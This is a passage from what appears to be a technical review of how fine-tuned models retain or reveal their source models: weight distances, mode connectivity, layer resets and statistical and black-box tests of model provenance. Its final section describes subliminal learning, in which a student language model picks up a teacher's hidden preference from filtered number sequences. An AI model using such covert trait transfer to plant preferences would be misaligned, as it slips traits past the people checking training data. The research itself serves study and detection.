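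Even with good controls, the amount of change would not show which layers the fine-tuned model depends on. Li and colleagues estimated how much each connection between components contributed to sentiment classification, translation and question answering. They masked the relevant input words, such as those expressing a film reviewer's opinion, and used gradients to estimate how the altered activations would affect the answer. The components on the 400 most important connections were enough to preserve at least 90% of performance. These components were concentrated in particular layers, which were largely unrelated to the layers where fine-tuning had changed attention or representations most.

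## What the weights show: distance, shared loss basins and tests of common origin

Comparing activations requires a set of inputs, and the choice of inputs affects the result. Comparing weights avoids that choice. The simplest method treats all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers, θ, and calculates the straight-line distance between two such lists:

‖θ_A − θ_B‖ = √( Σ_i (θ_A,i − θ_B,i)² )

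Neyshabur and colleagues measured this distance between the ResNet-50s in their transfer experiments:

| Target data | Two siblings | Fine-tuned and source | Two scratch-trained | Scratch-trained and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest x-rays | 200 | 237 | 255 | 598 |
| Clip art | 178 | 157 | 822 | 812 |
| Sketches | 219 | 195 | 777 | 785 |
| Photographs | 193 | 165 | 815 | 797 |

On clip art, sketches and photographs, the scratch-trained models ended up about four times as far apart as the siblings. On chest x-rays they were only 1.3 times as far apart, which makes them look almost as closely related as siblings. That impression is probably wrong. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) reports that the weights of independently trained networks typically have a cosine similarity close to zero, which means that the two lists are nearly perpendicular.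 By Pythagoras's theorem, the distance between them then depends only on their lengths:

‖θ_A − θ_B‖² ≈ ‖θ_A‖² + ‖θ_B‖²

If the two scratch-trained models in each row have weight vectors of equal length, the table implies a length of about 181 for the x-ray models and 549 to 582 for the others. The source model's length then comes out at 550 to 570 in all four rows, which is consistent with it being the same model each time. So the x-ray models seem to be close together only because their weights are small.

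Two siblings that had each moved 237 from the source in unrelated directions would be about 336 apart. The x-ray siblings are only 200 apart, so much of their movement was in the same direction. Their CKA scores also pointed to shared changes. Some of the shared movement may be shrinkage, since many training recipes steadily pull all weights towards zero.

Distance also depends on the training settings. In plain gradient descent, step t changes the weights by the learning rate η_t times the gradient g_t, so the distance from the starting point is at most Σ η_t‖g_t‖. A higher learning rate or a longer run raises this limit, whatever the network learns. Distance can also grow while the network's function stays the same. In many networks, multiplying a unit's incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten doesn't change the output.

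Matsoukas and colleagues made a fairer comparison by using the same learning rate whether networks started from full pretrained weights or from weight statistics. The pretrained weights generally stayed near their initial values, especially where pretraining improved performance most. When they transferred only the lower layers, those layers moved further. Some layers changed substantially in every condition, including the first layer of the vision transformers and the first block at each image scale in ResNet-50.

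### The line between two networks

The loss landscape is a network's loss, or prediction error, as a function of its weights. One can picture each setting of the weights as a location and the loss as its height. Training moves downhill, and a basin is a region of low loss. A winding low-loss path seems to connect almost any two trained networks, so its existence says little about how they are related. Researchers therefore usually test the straight line:

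θ_α = (1 − α)θ_A + αθ_B, for α from 0 to 1

At α = 0.5, every weight is the average of the corresponding weights in the two networks. The barrier is the largest amount by which the loss on this line exceeds what one would get by averaging the losses at the two ends:

barrier = max over α of [ L(θ_α) − (1 − α)L(θ_A) − αL(θ_B) ]

A barrier can appear even between networks that compute the same function. Suppose a network has two hidden units, each of which outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. One unit receives x, the other receives −x, and the network adds their outputs to get |x|. A second network has the same two units in the opposite order. Averaging the two networks' weights gives both units an input weight of zero, so the output is zero for every x.

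Neyshabur and colleagues found no barrier between siblings on photographs, sketches or chest x-rays, and some networks on the line between siblings performed slightly better than either sibling. Pairs of models trained from scratch had clear barriers between them, even when both started from the same random weights. They also extended the line beyond the siblings to find the edge of the basin. For photographs, the average test error in the basin was 21.1%, and the error at a random point typically differed from that average by less than 0.4 percentage points.

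Barriers can form between networks with the same random start, so common initial weights are not enough to prevent them. To examine why, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, copied a network partway through training, slightly altered one copy, and trained both on the same data in the same order. Changing a single weight early in training reliably produced a barrier between the final networks, but the same change later in training did not. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) describes a similar result for pairs that train together and then separate. Once they share enough training, a low-loss line connects them, and this can happen well before training is complete.

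Siblings share all of pretraining, so we would expect them to be connected. Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained networks tolerate changes orders of magnitude larger than randomly initialized ones do. But this tolerance varied greatly between tasks, and more pretraining sometimes made language models less stable. They also found that weight distance and barrier height correlate strongly in some settings but not in general, so neither measure can replace the other.

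The similarity between siblings' weights may lie in a small number of important directions. A layer's top singular vectors are the directions that its weights amplify most. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports an experiment that disturbed these directions early in training, before they had settled. As the disturbance grew, loss barriers appeared between the final networks and their top singular vectors stopped agreeing. The paper suggests that averaging two networks preserves the strong directions they share and cancels the weaker ones they don't, which would do little damage.

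The absence of a barrier is evidence of shared training only if nobody has aligned the networks first. In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) aligned independently trained transformers with transformations that leave each network's function unchanged, such as reordering attention heads and rotating internal activations. They adjusted both networks to minimise the loss along the line between them. The barrier almost vanished for language models with 160 million parameters and was small for models with billions. The barrier in the original weights therefore came largely from how the two networks arranged their units and directions.

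### Does a shared basin mean shared features?

Two models can lie in the same basin and use entirely different information. For example, a linear model might predict w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where the correct answer always equals x₁ and x₂ always equals x₁ in the training data. Any weights that add up to 1 give perfect predictions on that data. One model can use only x₁ (weights 1 and 0) and another only x₂ (weights 0 and 1). Every model on the line between them also has zero training loss, but the two models' predictions differ whenever x₁ and x₂ do.

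Deep networks in one basin can also make different predictions. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) trained groups of networks within a single basin to imitate networks from other basins. For convolutional networks, combining the predictions of such a group worked almost as well as combining those of networks from separate basins. Such combinations work well only when the networks make somewhat different errors. Without information from other basins, the researchers had difficulty finding such varied networks, so ordinary fine-tuning may seldom produce them.

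The reverse inference, from a barrier to different features, has more support. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) define two networks as mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave their predictions unaffected. They conjecture that if a barrier remains after allowing for reordered units and other symmetries, the networks are mechanistically different. They prove this for a simplified network with one hidden layer and test it in larger ones.

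The tests used CIFAR-10 images, some with a small added box whose position indicated the class. Networks were trained on a mixture of images with and without the box, then fine-tuned on images without it. At small and medium learning rates, the fine-tuned model generally stayed connected to its source by a low-loss line and still relied on the box. A large learning rate produced a loss barrier between the two models, and the fine-tuned model stopped relying on the box.

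They then designed a method, connectivity-based fine-tuning, to remove such a dependence. It rewards a barrier between the fine-tuned model and its source, and makes each class's average representation similar with and without the box. The table compares it with ordinary fine-tuning at a medium learning rate. Both methods fine-tuned the model on 2,500 images without boxes, while 60% of the source model's training images had boxes.

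| Test images | Ordinary fine-tuning | Connectivity-based fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7% | 74.1% |
| Box in the position for the correct class | 98.4% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random position | 23.6% | 73.4% |
| Box in its original position, but a different picture | 83.4% | 8.75% |

In the last row, a high score means that the model based its answer on the box instead of the picture. The ordinary fine-tuned model did this even though its fine-tuning data contained no boxes, so it had kept the feature and still used it. Accuracy on images without boxes would not have revealed this, since the two models differed by only 1.6 points.

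Models in one basin may also differ in how much they rely on an old feature. When 90% of the source model's images had boxes, the score on that last test was 90.7% after fine-tuning at a small learning rate and 46.6% at a medium rate. Lubana and colleagues generally saw no barrier between the source and the fine-tuned models at either rate. Their barrier results come from a different set of fine-tuning runs, though, so this evidence is only suggestive.

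Models fine-tuned from the same source can also end up in different basins. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) compared BERT models fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The models differed only in the order of the training data and the random initial weights of the new output layer. They performed similarly on ordinary test sentences but differently on HANS, a set of sentence pairs on which simple word matching fails. Loss stayed low along straight lines between the weights of the best models on HANS, and between those of the worst, but there were barriers of higher loss between the two groups.

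The researchers sorted all the siblings into basins using the convexity gap, the highest barrier on any part of the line between two models. This picks up a local bump that a comparison with the two ends might miss. Models in the smaller cluster relied on which words the sentences shared, regardless of order, while those in the larger cluster were sensitive to grammatical structure. Models near the edge of a cluster sometimes moved into the other as training continued, but those near the centre became more firmly part of their own. The researchers looked for a reordering of units that would align the two groups better and found none.

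For language models, a barrier does not rule out a common source, and it may reflect a difference in strategy that does not show up in ordinary test accuracy. Juneja and colleagues suggest that image classifiers may be different because they can often succeed by combining local textures and curves, whereas grammar applies to a whole sentence. But Lubana and colleagues found barriers between image models and their sources when fine-tuning changed what the models relied on, so the difference may come partly from the tasks and training settings.

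### Resetting one layer at a time

An investigator can test whether a fine-tuned model still works with some of its source weights by restoring one layer at a time to its pretrained values and leaving the rest alone. If accuracy hardly falls, the task did not need fine-tuning's changes to that layer. If it falls sharply, the layer is critical. Unlike weight distance, this test distinguishes a large change that has no effect from a small one that matters.

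Neyshabur and colleagues used such resets on their chest x-ray models. The output layer was critical in the fine-tuned model, as expected, because it started from random weights. The first convolutional layer was also critical, even though its representation had stayed closest to the source model's. Evidently, a layer can keep much of its old representation while the model still depends on how fine-tuning changed that layer.

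A reset tests only the two ends of the path between a layer's initial and final weights. Module criticality, a measure that Neyshabur and colleagues adapted from earlier work, also takes account of the points between them. Let θ⁰ be the layer's initial weights and θᶠ its final ones. The investigator moves the layer part of the way back, to (1 − α)θ⁰ + αθᶠ, and adds random noise of size σ. The criticality is

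μ = min over α and σ of α²‖θᶠ − θ⁰‖² / σ²

subject to the network's average error staying below a chosen limit. If the layer can return all the way to its initial weights, α is 0 and so is the criticality. If it has to stay near its final weights and tolerates little noise, the criticality is high. Criticality rose towards the output, which Neyshabur and colleagues interpret as a sign that lower layers contain more general features. Layers in scratch-trained models were more sensitive and often had a point on the path where their tolerance for noise changed abruptly. The researchers could not tell whether this marked a move into another basin.

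Matsoukas and colleagues reset layers in networks trained on each of their five medical datasets. As a control, they compared networks that started from full pretrained weights, where a reset restores features learned from ImageNet, with networks that started only from weight statistics, where a reset restores random weights. The networks with full pretrained weights had few critical layers, while the others tolerated resets less well. The difference was smallest for ResNet-50 on chest x-rays and tissue samples, where pretraining also improved performance least.

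Vision transformers with full pretrained weights tolerated resets at almost any depth, but ResNet-50 did not tolerate them in its final layers or where the image scale changes. In transformers that received pretrained weights only in their lower layers, the critical layers were often at the boundary between the pretrained and random weights. These transformers had learned to connect the two parts there and left most of the pretrained weights usable.

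The control matters because resetting a layer can be harmless for reasons unrelated to pretraining. Some layers contribute little to the output, and many networks have connections that carry information around a layer, so even random weights may do little damage. If resetting a layer to its pretrained weights is harmless but resetting it to random weights is not, the pretrained weights must still be useful to the fine-tuned model. Testing layers one at a time can miss combined effects, because resets that are harmless individually may cause serious damage together.

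### Testing whether two models share an origin

When a model's history is unknown, an investigator may first need to establish whether it descends from a suspected source. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) developed a statistical test for this in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. Its null hypothesis is that the two models' weights are independent, which is true if their training began from independent random weights. Two models that started this way count as independent even if they were trained on the same text. A distilled copy also counts as independent, because it is a new network trained from its own random weights to imitate another model's outputs.

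The test relies on the order of hidden units being arbitrary. Before training, every order of a layer's random units is equally likely. Standard training methods treat all units alike, so reordering the units before training gives the same result as reordering them afterward. A trained model with its units reordered is therefore as likely an outcome of training as the original. Statisticians call such copies exchangeable. An investigator can use them to see what other training runs might have produced without doing those runs.

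An unrelated model should be no more similar to the original than to copies of the original whose hidden units have been reordered. A descendant should be more similar to the original, because its units began in the original's order. To test this, the investigator makes T reordered copies, ranks the original among them by similarity to the second model, and divides its rank by T + 1. The result is the p-value that Gröger and colleagues used to calibrate similarity scores, except that this test shuffles hidden units instead of inputs. It is exact for any measure of similarity and needs no assumption about how the second model was trained. The test can also correct a problem with raw distance: earlier researchers had found that a model and its fine-tuned descendant could be further apart than two unrelated models. Reordering does not change the size of the weights, so the comparison removes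 size as a source of error.

The weakness is the number of copies. With 99, p cannot be lower than 0.01. Among 141 unrelated pairs, one would expect about one to reach that value by chance, and ruling out coincidence more firmly would take far more copies. Zhu and colleagues therefore devised a statistic whose distribution for unrelated models is known in advance:

1. Take a weight matrix from the same layer in each model, with one row for each hidden unit.
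2. Calculate the cosine similarity between every row in one model and every row in the other.
3. Pair each unit with one unit in the other model so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
4. Measure how closely this pairing follows the original order, using Spearman's rank correlation.

For h units, where π(i) is the partner of unit i, the correlation is

r = 1 − 6 Σ (π(i) − i)² / (h(h² − 1))

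A perfect match in order gives r = 1. With four units, swapping the partners of the last two gives r = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. If the models are independent, every pairing is equally likely, so a standard formula converts r into a p-value. The investigator can apply the same procedure to activations. Because the units of each layer can be reordered separately, the p-values from different layers are independent, and Fisher's method combines them into one.

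Zhu and colleagues tested 21 language models of the Llama-7B design for common origin. The test found all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs. Whether computed from weights or activations, the combined p-values for the related pairs were below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, the smallest value the software could represent at full precision. One of the models, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens after Llama 2, equal to 37.5% of Llama 2's own training. The test also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, to Llama 2-70B.

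Similar training data did not produce false positives. The researchers trained two OLMo models on the same text, in different orders and from different random initial weights. At four points in training, from 100 million to 18 billion tokens, the weight-based p-values ranged from 0.64 to 0.82. Representation measures such as CKA often give high scores to unrelated networks trained on similar data, so the test is much more specific in this respect.

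A tiny p-value is strong evidence that two models are related, but it does not show how much the fine-tuned model kept. In a layer with 8,192 units, a rank correlation of just 0.1 would give a p-value below 10⁻¹⁸. The order of the units could therefore reveal Llemma's origin even if further training had altered much of what the units respond to. Conversely, a distilled copy can have much of another model's knowledge but no detectable relationship in its weights. The test detects common origin, but it cannot determine whether one model descends from the other or both descend from a third.

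### Altered models and copied parts

Anyone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat the exact test by reordering its hidden units, which has no effect on its output. Zhu and colleagues' second test works even then. It uses the feed-forward layers of Llama-style models, which compute

D(σ(Gx) ⊙ Ux)

Here x is the layer's input, σ is a simple nonlinear function, and ⊙ multiplies the two results unit by unit. Each hidden unit has one row in the matrix G and one in U. The investigator pairs the units of the two models once by their activations from G and again by their activations from U, then checks whether the two pairings agree. Reordering the units changes both pairings in the same way, so they still agree if the models are related, but there is no reason to expect agreement if the models are unrelated.

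This version has no proof that its p-values are exact, but its results for the 141 unrelated Llama-7B pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as true p-values would be, and all 69 related pairs scored near zero. It also works on models with other kinds of feed-forward layer if the investigator first trains a layer of the required form to imitate the original layer in each model, then compares the two imitations. This method identified a fine-tuned version of GPT-2, with a value of about 3 × 10⁻⁶¹.

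To imitate a determined attempt at concealment, the researchers took Vicuna, a model fine-tuned from Llama 2, and replaced its feed-forward layers one at a time. They made each replacement twice as wide and trained it from random weights to reproduce the original layer's output. The test still linked every replacement to the corresponding layer in Llama 2, even though the replacements had inherited no weights. For a single layer, a positive result from this version of the test can therefore reflect either copied behaviour or common origin. The exact test does not have this ambiguity.

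The second test can also locate inherited parts. Meta made Llama 3.2-3B by cutting down Llama 3.1-8B. Zhu and colleagues compared all 32 blocks of the larger model with all 28 of the smaller one and identified which blocks the smaller model had probably inherited. They used a threshold of 0.0001, so they could expect about 0.09 false matches among the 896 pairs. Within the first block, the 8,192 units that Meta kept seemed to come from throughout the original 14,336.

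The matching statistic from the exact test can also be applied to individual weight matrices. StripedHyena-Nous-7B is a hybrid model that took some of its layers from Mistral-7B. In its first block, a matrix in the attention layer showed clear signs of a common origin (p ≈ 10⁻¹⁹⁰), but the two matrices that feed into the feed-forward layer's hidden units showed none (p = 0.52 and 0.72).

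## What the outputs show: shared mistakes and black-box tests of origin

Many companies offer their models only through a service that returns answers, so an outside investigator cannot examine the weights or activations. The answers can still contain evidence that two models share a source. Shared mistakes are usually more informative than shared right answers, because any two good models give mostly the same right answers.

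### Counting shared mistakes

Suppose two models are each 90% accurate on the same 1,000 test items, so each gets 100 wrong. If their errors were independent, the second model would miss about a tenth of the items the first model missed, so they would share about 10 errors. Each would make another 90 errors of its own, and both would be right on the other 810 items. Counting the items both get right and the items both get wrong, they would agree on 820, or 82%. If they shared 70 errors instead, each would have 30 of its own, both would be right on 870 items, and they would agree on 94%.

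Much of that 94% comes simply from the models' high accuracy. Cohen's kappa removes this part by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here κ is (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.67. A value of 0 means the models agree no more often than they would if their errors were independent, and 1 means they fail on exactly the same items.

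Unrelated models also score above 0, because some items are harder than others. Suppose two such models never fail on 800 easy items, and each fails at random on half of the remaining 200. Both are still 90% accurate, but they now share about 50 errors and agree on 90% of items, so κ is 0.44. Pairs of models trained from scratch show how much agreement to expect from item difficulty. If those pairs scored 0.44 and two siblings scored 0.67, only the difference could be due to the siblings' shared source.

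Differences in accuracy also limit κ. A model with 100 errors and a model with 200 can share at most 100, so their κ can't exceed about 0.62. A fine-tuned model may therefore have a low κ with a scratch-trained one partly because it is more accurate.

Neyshabur and colleagues counted the items that only one model in a pair got wrong, using chest x-rays and their collections of photographs, clip art and sketches. On each kind of data, the count was lower for two siblings than for a fine-tuned model paired with one trained from scratch. But the fine-tuned models were more accurate, and the researchers did not correct for this. If errors are independent, only one of two models is wrong on 9.5% of items when both are 95% accurate, and on 18% when both are 90% accurate. Accuracy could therefore explain some of the difference.

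It does not so easily explain which items the models got wrong. The images that a fine-tuned model misclassified and a model trained from scratch got right were mostly ambiguous, and a second fine-tuned model failed on very similar images. The images that only the model trained from scratch got wrong included many easy ones. Neyshabur and colleagues suggest that pretraining gives a network a stronger prior, which makes it harder to adapt to the target data. This is plausible, but they based it on looking at examples and did not measure it.

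### Comparing models that do different tasks

A source model that names 1,000 kinds of object and a fine-tuned model that names flowers share no labels, so an investigator cannot count the mistakes they have in common. *ModelDiff* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by comparing how much each model's output changes when an image is altered in the same way.

They start with ordinary images and make an adversarial version of each, altered slightly to change the source model's output. Ordinary images alone can't show whether two models are related, because any two competent classifiers give similar outputs for two cats and different outputs for a cat and a dog. Adversarial images lie near a model's decision boundary, where its output switches from one answer to another. The exact position of this boundary differs between unrelated models, but a fine-tuned model tends to inherit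 it along with the source's weaknesses.

The method looks for altered images x′ that maximise

mean ‖f(x_i′) − f(x_i)‖ + λ × mean ‖f(x_i′) − f(x_j′)‖

where f is the source model's output. The first term rewards alterations that change the output a lot. The second rewards variety among the altered images' outputs, so that they cover more of the boundary. If the investigator has the source model's weights, gradients show which alterations to make.

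The decision distance vector of a model has one number for each pair of images:

v_i = distance between f(x_i) and f(x_i′)

Each distance is between two outputs of the same model, so the models being compared can have different classes. The similarity of two models is the cosine of the angle between their vectors of distances. Suppose a source model's distances for three pairs are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8. A model with distances of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.6 reacts less strongly but in the same pattern, and the cosine is 0.99. The cosine is 0.34 for a model with distances of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.1.

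The score for unrelated models is well above 0, because distances are never negative. For example, two long vectors of independent random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine of about 0.75. Li and colleagues therefore set a threshold for each source model, using the highest score among reference models that resemble the source but do not come from it.

Their benchmark contains 144 pairs of related image models, all ultimately based on two networks pretrained on ImageNet. A result counted as correct only if the related pair scored higher than all 71 unrelated pairs used for comparison. The table also gives results for comparing activations in the last convolutional layer, which requires access to both models' internals.

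| How one model was made from the other | Pairs | Decision distance vectors | Last-layer activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 12 | 100% | 100% |
| Removing or rounding weights, with or without fine-tuning | 96 | 100% | 100% |
| Distillation into a network of the same design | 24 | 100% | 50% |
| Training a network of another design on its outputs | 12 | 0% | Not possible |

The overall result was 91.7%. The method found all the fine-tuned models, including the four in which every layer could change. It failed on all 12 "stolen" models, whose makers had used the original only to label training data.

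The method identified all of the distilled models, even though they had not inherited any weights. A high score is therefore evidence of similar decision boundaries, which a network can acquire either by inheriting another network's weights or by learning to imitate its activations. A high score is weak evidence of useful knowledge. Scores generally rose with accuracy, but the method also identified MobileNet models that performed poorly after losing 80% of their weights.

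When neither model's weights were available, Li and colleagues searched for adversarial images by random trial. The test's accuracy reached 70% to 80%, then fell as the search continued, because the altered images began to affect unrelated models in the same way. The method requires both models to accept inputs of the same shape, and it cannot show which of two related models came first.

### Agreement on the next word

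Language models mostly share one task, predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, so their answers are easier to compare. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give two models the same T short random prompts and calculate the share on which they choose the same next token:

μ = (number of prompts with the same next token) / T

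They avoid prompts with obvious continuations, such as the start of a famous quotation, because almost every model completes these in the same way.

No fixed value of μ proves descent, so the researchers also compare the tested model with several control models that are not its source. For each control, they use a z-test to check whether the suspected source agrees with the tested model significantly more often than that control does. Suppose the tested model agrees with the suspected source on 55% of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 48%. The difference is about 3.1 standard errors, and the p-value is about 0.0009.

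The suspected source must be significantly more similar to the fine-tuned model than every control is. With m controls, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/m, the next at most 0.05/(m − 1), and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. This Holm-Bonferroni correction allows for the greater risk of a false positive when there are many tests. When there is no particular suspect, the investigator tests the most similar candidate against all the other candidates and controls.

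Nikolić and colleagues tested this on more than 600 models from Hugging Face. Set A contains general-purpose models with one to four billion parameters, and set B contains smaller, more varied models. Precision is the share of positive verdicts that were correct, and recall is the share of derived models that the test traced to their source.

| Prompts | Set A: precision | Set A: recall | Set B: precision | Set B: recall |
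|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

With 3,000 prompts, precision was 90% to 95% and recall was 80% to 90%. Results were similar with only 500 prompts when these were chosen because the candidate sources and controls gave varied answers to them.

Unlike in most statistical tests, more data makes positive verdicts less reliable here, because a larger test can detect weaker similarities, some of which have causes other than descent, such as similar training data. A low p-value is evidence that the suspected source agrees more than the controls do, but not that descent is the reason.

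The test therefore depends heavily on the choice of controls. With only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55% on set A and below 10% on set B, which includes models for medicine and computer code. A coding model will agree more with another coding model than with general-purpose controls, even if the two are unrelated, so the test can wrongly link them. It can also miss a real link when a control secretly comes from the same source, because that control then agrees with the tested model for the same reason the suspect does.

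Extensive fine-tuning can also hide a model's origin. With 3,000 prompts, the true source was the most similar model in 93% of cases in set A and 89% in set B. In the remaining cases, another model's outputs matched the fine-tuned model's at least as often as the true source's did, and more prompts are unlikely to help much.

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found a case that no choice of controls can fix. EleutherAI, a research group, trained two Pythia models with 1.4 billion parameters separately, one on a large text collection called the Pile and the other on the same collection with duplicates removed. The researchers measured agreement with the first model on passages from the Pile:

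| Model compared with Pythia-1.4B | Agreement on the next token |
|---|---|
| Ten unrelated controls | 48.8% to 64.5% |
| One model fine-tuned from it | 77.1% |
| Another model fine-tuned from it | 82.1% |
| The independently trained twin | 79.8% |

The z-test would wrongly indicate that the twins have a common origin, with a p-value of about 0.00001. Adding the twin to the controls would prevent this mistake, but the test would then miss the first fine-tuned model, which agrees with its source less than the twin does. The passages may have made the problem worse, since the Pythia models were trained on this collection, whereas Nikolić and colleagues use random prompts. Even so, the example shows that shared training data can produce as much agreement as descent.

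If an investigator already knows a model's origin, the same figures help show what the model still knows from its source. The fine-tuned model matches Pythia on 77% of Pile passages, while unrelated models match it on at most 65%. Ordinary fine-tuning data could hardly have taught it this extra agreement, so it must have kept some of what its source learned from the Pile. The twin reached 80% without inheriting any weights, so the extra agreement probably reflects knowledge of the text more than the quirks of one network.

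The missing 23 percentage points are harder to interpret. Some may be forgotten knowledge, and some may be a change of style that fine-tuning was meant to produce. A model can also stop giving an answer that its activations still contain, as the probe experiments showed.

### Traces of the training order

Kuditipudi and colleagues use the order of the training examples to tell whether one model descends from another or was only trained on the same data. Language models memorise recent training examples slightly better than earlier ones. Developers normally shuffle the data at random, so a model trained separately on the same text should not do better on the examples that came late in the other model's training.

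The investigator takes a sample of the source model's training examples, finds how probable the tested model considers each one, and calculates

ρ = rank correlation of [log p_tested(x_i) − log p_reference(x_i)] with t_i

Here x_i is a training example and t_i is the point at which the source model was trained on it. Some passages are easier than others for any model to predict. Subtracting the log-probability from an unrelated reference model removes much of this variation. If the tested model is independent of the source's training run, the expected correlation is 0, and a standard formula gives the p-value.

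The correlations are small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but a large sample makes them detectable. With 100,000 examples, a correlation of 0.02 gives a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁰. Across more than 40 models fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo, the p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. Three of those six, with p-values above 10⁻⁵, had become much worse at predicting their original training text, with losses of 4.5 to 5.6 compared with about 3 for their sources.

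The test also gets the Pythia twins right. Using the order of Pythia-1.4B's training data, it gave a p-value of 7 × 10⁻⁹ for the fine-tuned model with 77.1% agreement and 0.96 for the independent twin. It also revealed that a published version of Pythia-2.8B was apparently mislabelled. That version was described as trained on the data without duplicates, but it showed no trace of that data's order (p = 0.91) and a clear trace of the full collection's order (p ≈ 10⁻⁶⁰).

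Unlike most tests of origin, this one detects something the tested model has retained, a faint memory of particular training examples. In the largest Pythia model tested this way (6.9 billion parameters), the trace of the first 70,000 training steps was still clear after 70,000 more (p ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁶⁶). As with the tests on weights, a small p-value does not mean the model has retained much.

The main obstacle is that the investigator needs a sample of the source's training data in its original order, which few developers publish. The test works best if the service returns token probabilities, but if it returns only text, the investigator can estimate them by sampling. For OLMo-7B, sampling a single token after each of three million prefixes gave a p-value of 0.00016.

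Kuditipudi and colleagues also tested text from models they could not query. They repeated the final part of the source model's training several times with the data in a new order, then checked whether the text was more probable under the source than under these copies. In experiments with very small models, 320 tokens of text were enough for a p-value below 0.001. The test lost its power when the model that produced the text had been fine-tuned on as little as 1% of the original amount of data.

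### Prompts that work on one family of models

In *Model Correlation Detection via Random Selection Probing*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a test that needs no training data. They add a string of apparently meaningless words to a request for a random letter from a to z, then change the words repeatedly until the source model chooses a particular letter. They create 500 such strings and test whether the same strings produce the intended letters in another model.

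An unrelated model should choose the intended letter about once in 26 attempts, so the expected number of hits is 500/26, or about 19. The p-value is the probability of getting at least the observed number of hits, X, by chance:

p = P(X ≥ observed hits), where X follows a binomial distribution with 500 trials and probability 1/26

A string could also work for an obvious reason, such as containing an instruction to print the letter c, and would then work on almost any model. The test therefore uses only strings that work on the source but not on an unrelated model. Without this precaution, the test linked Mistral-7B to Qwen2.5-3B, an unrelated model, with a p-value as low as 5 × 10⁻¹¹, compared with a corresponding value of 0.29 when the precaution was used.

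The test correctly identified the origin of all nine language models that the researchers fine-tuned themselves, but the strength of the evidence varied widely. When they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B for 100 steps on mathematics problems, the p-value was around 10⁻²⁴⁰. After longer training on general instructions, at 20 times the learning rate, it was 0.00015, from only 37 hits out of 500. Most of the strings had stopped working in that case, but the few that still worked were enough to identify the model's origin.

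The number of surviving strings is not a reliable measure of how much the model kept, because the strings depend on accidental features of the source model's responses. Fine-tuning could remove these features without affecting the model's knowledge of geography or grammar. Unlike Kuditipudi and colleagues, Chen and colleagues do not test separately trained twins. But Qwen3-4B showed no link to Qwen2.5-3B, although both come from the same developer, which is some evidence that similar training methods are not enough to produce a match.

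The four tests differ in what the investigator must have:

| Test | Needed from the suspected source | Needed from the tested model | Result for an unrelated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision distance vectors | Outputs, and preferably weights | Outputs for chosen images | No higher than the reference models |
| Next-token agreement | Outputs | One token for each prompt | No higher than the controls |
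| Training order | Training examples in order | Token probabilities, or sampled tokens | No correlation |
| Random selection probing | Gradients or output probabilities | Text | About one hit in 26 |

Only one of them, the training-order test, gives the exact guarantee of a test on weights, and that guarantee holds only if the developer shuffled the data at random.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

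In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect called subliminal learning, in which one language model acquires another's preferences from data that seems unrelated to them. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) reproduced it in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They instructed a teacher model to love a certain animal and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything else, then fine-tuned a student, a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining examples. For some animals, the student then named the teacher's favourite far more often when asked for its own.

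Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer between models that had started from different random weights. A short calculation shows why a common start might matter. Suppose that teacher and student both start from weights θ₀, and that the teacher's training then changes its weights by a small amount Δ. On any input, this changes the teacher's output by about JΔ, where J is the table of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's, its weights change by

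step = η JᵀJΔ

where η is the learning rate. The product of this step with Δ is η‖JΔ‖², which is never negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, even if the input has no connection with the trait. If the student starts from other weights, it has a different J, and this guarantee disappears.

Experiments in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) support this account. A student trained only on the teacher's extra outputs, which were not part of the target task, acquired the teacher's ability only if both had the same initial weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) similarly argues that the student must already connect number patterns with preferences in the same way as the teacher.

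More recent evidence contradicts the strict version of this claim. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) varied what teacher and student had in common and, for each combination, counted the students that came to favour the target animal more than any control student. The control students had trained on numbers from a teacher with no added preference.

| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median rise among these, in percentage points |
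|---|---|---|
| Pythia: the same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: initial weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: data order, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: the same pretrained model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: initial weights, but not training text | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo: training text, but not initial weights | 48% | 3.4 |
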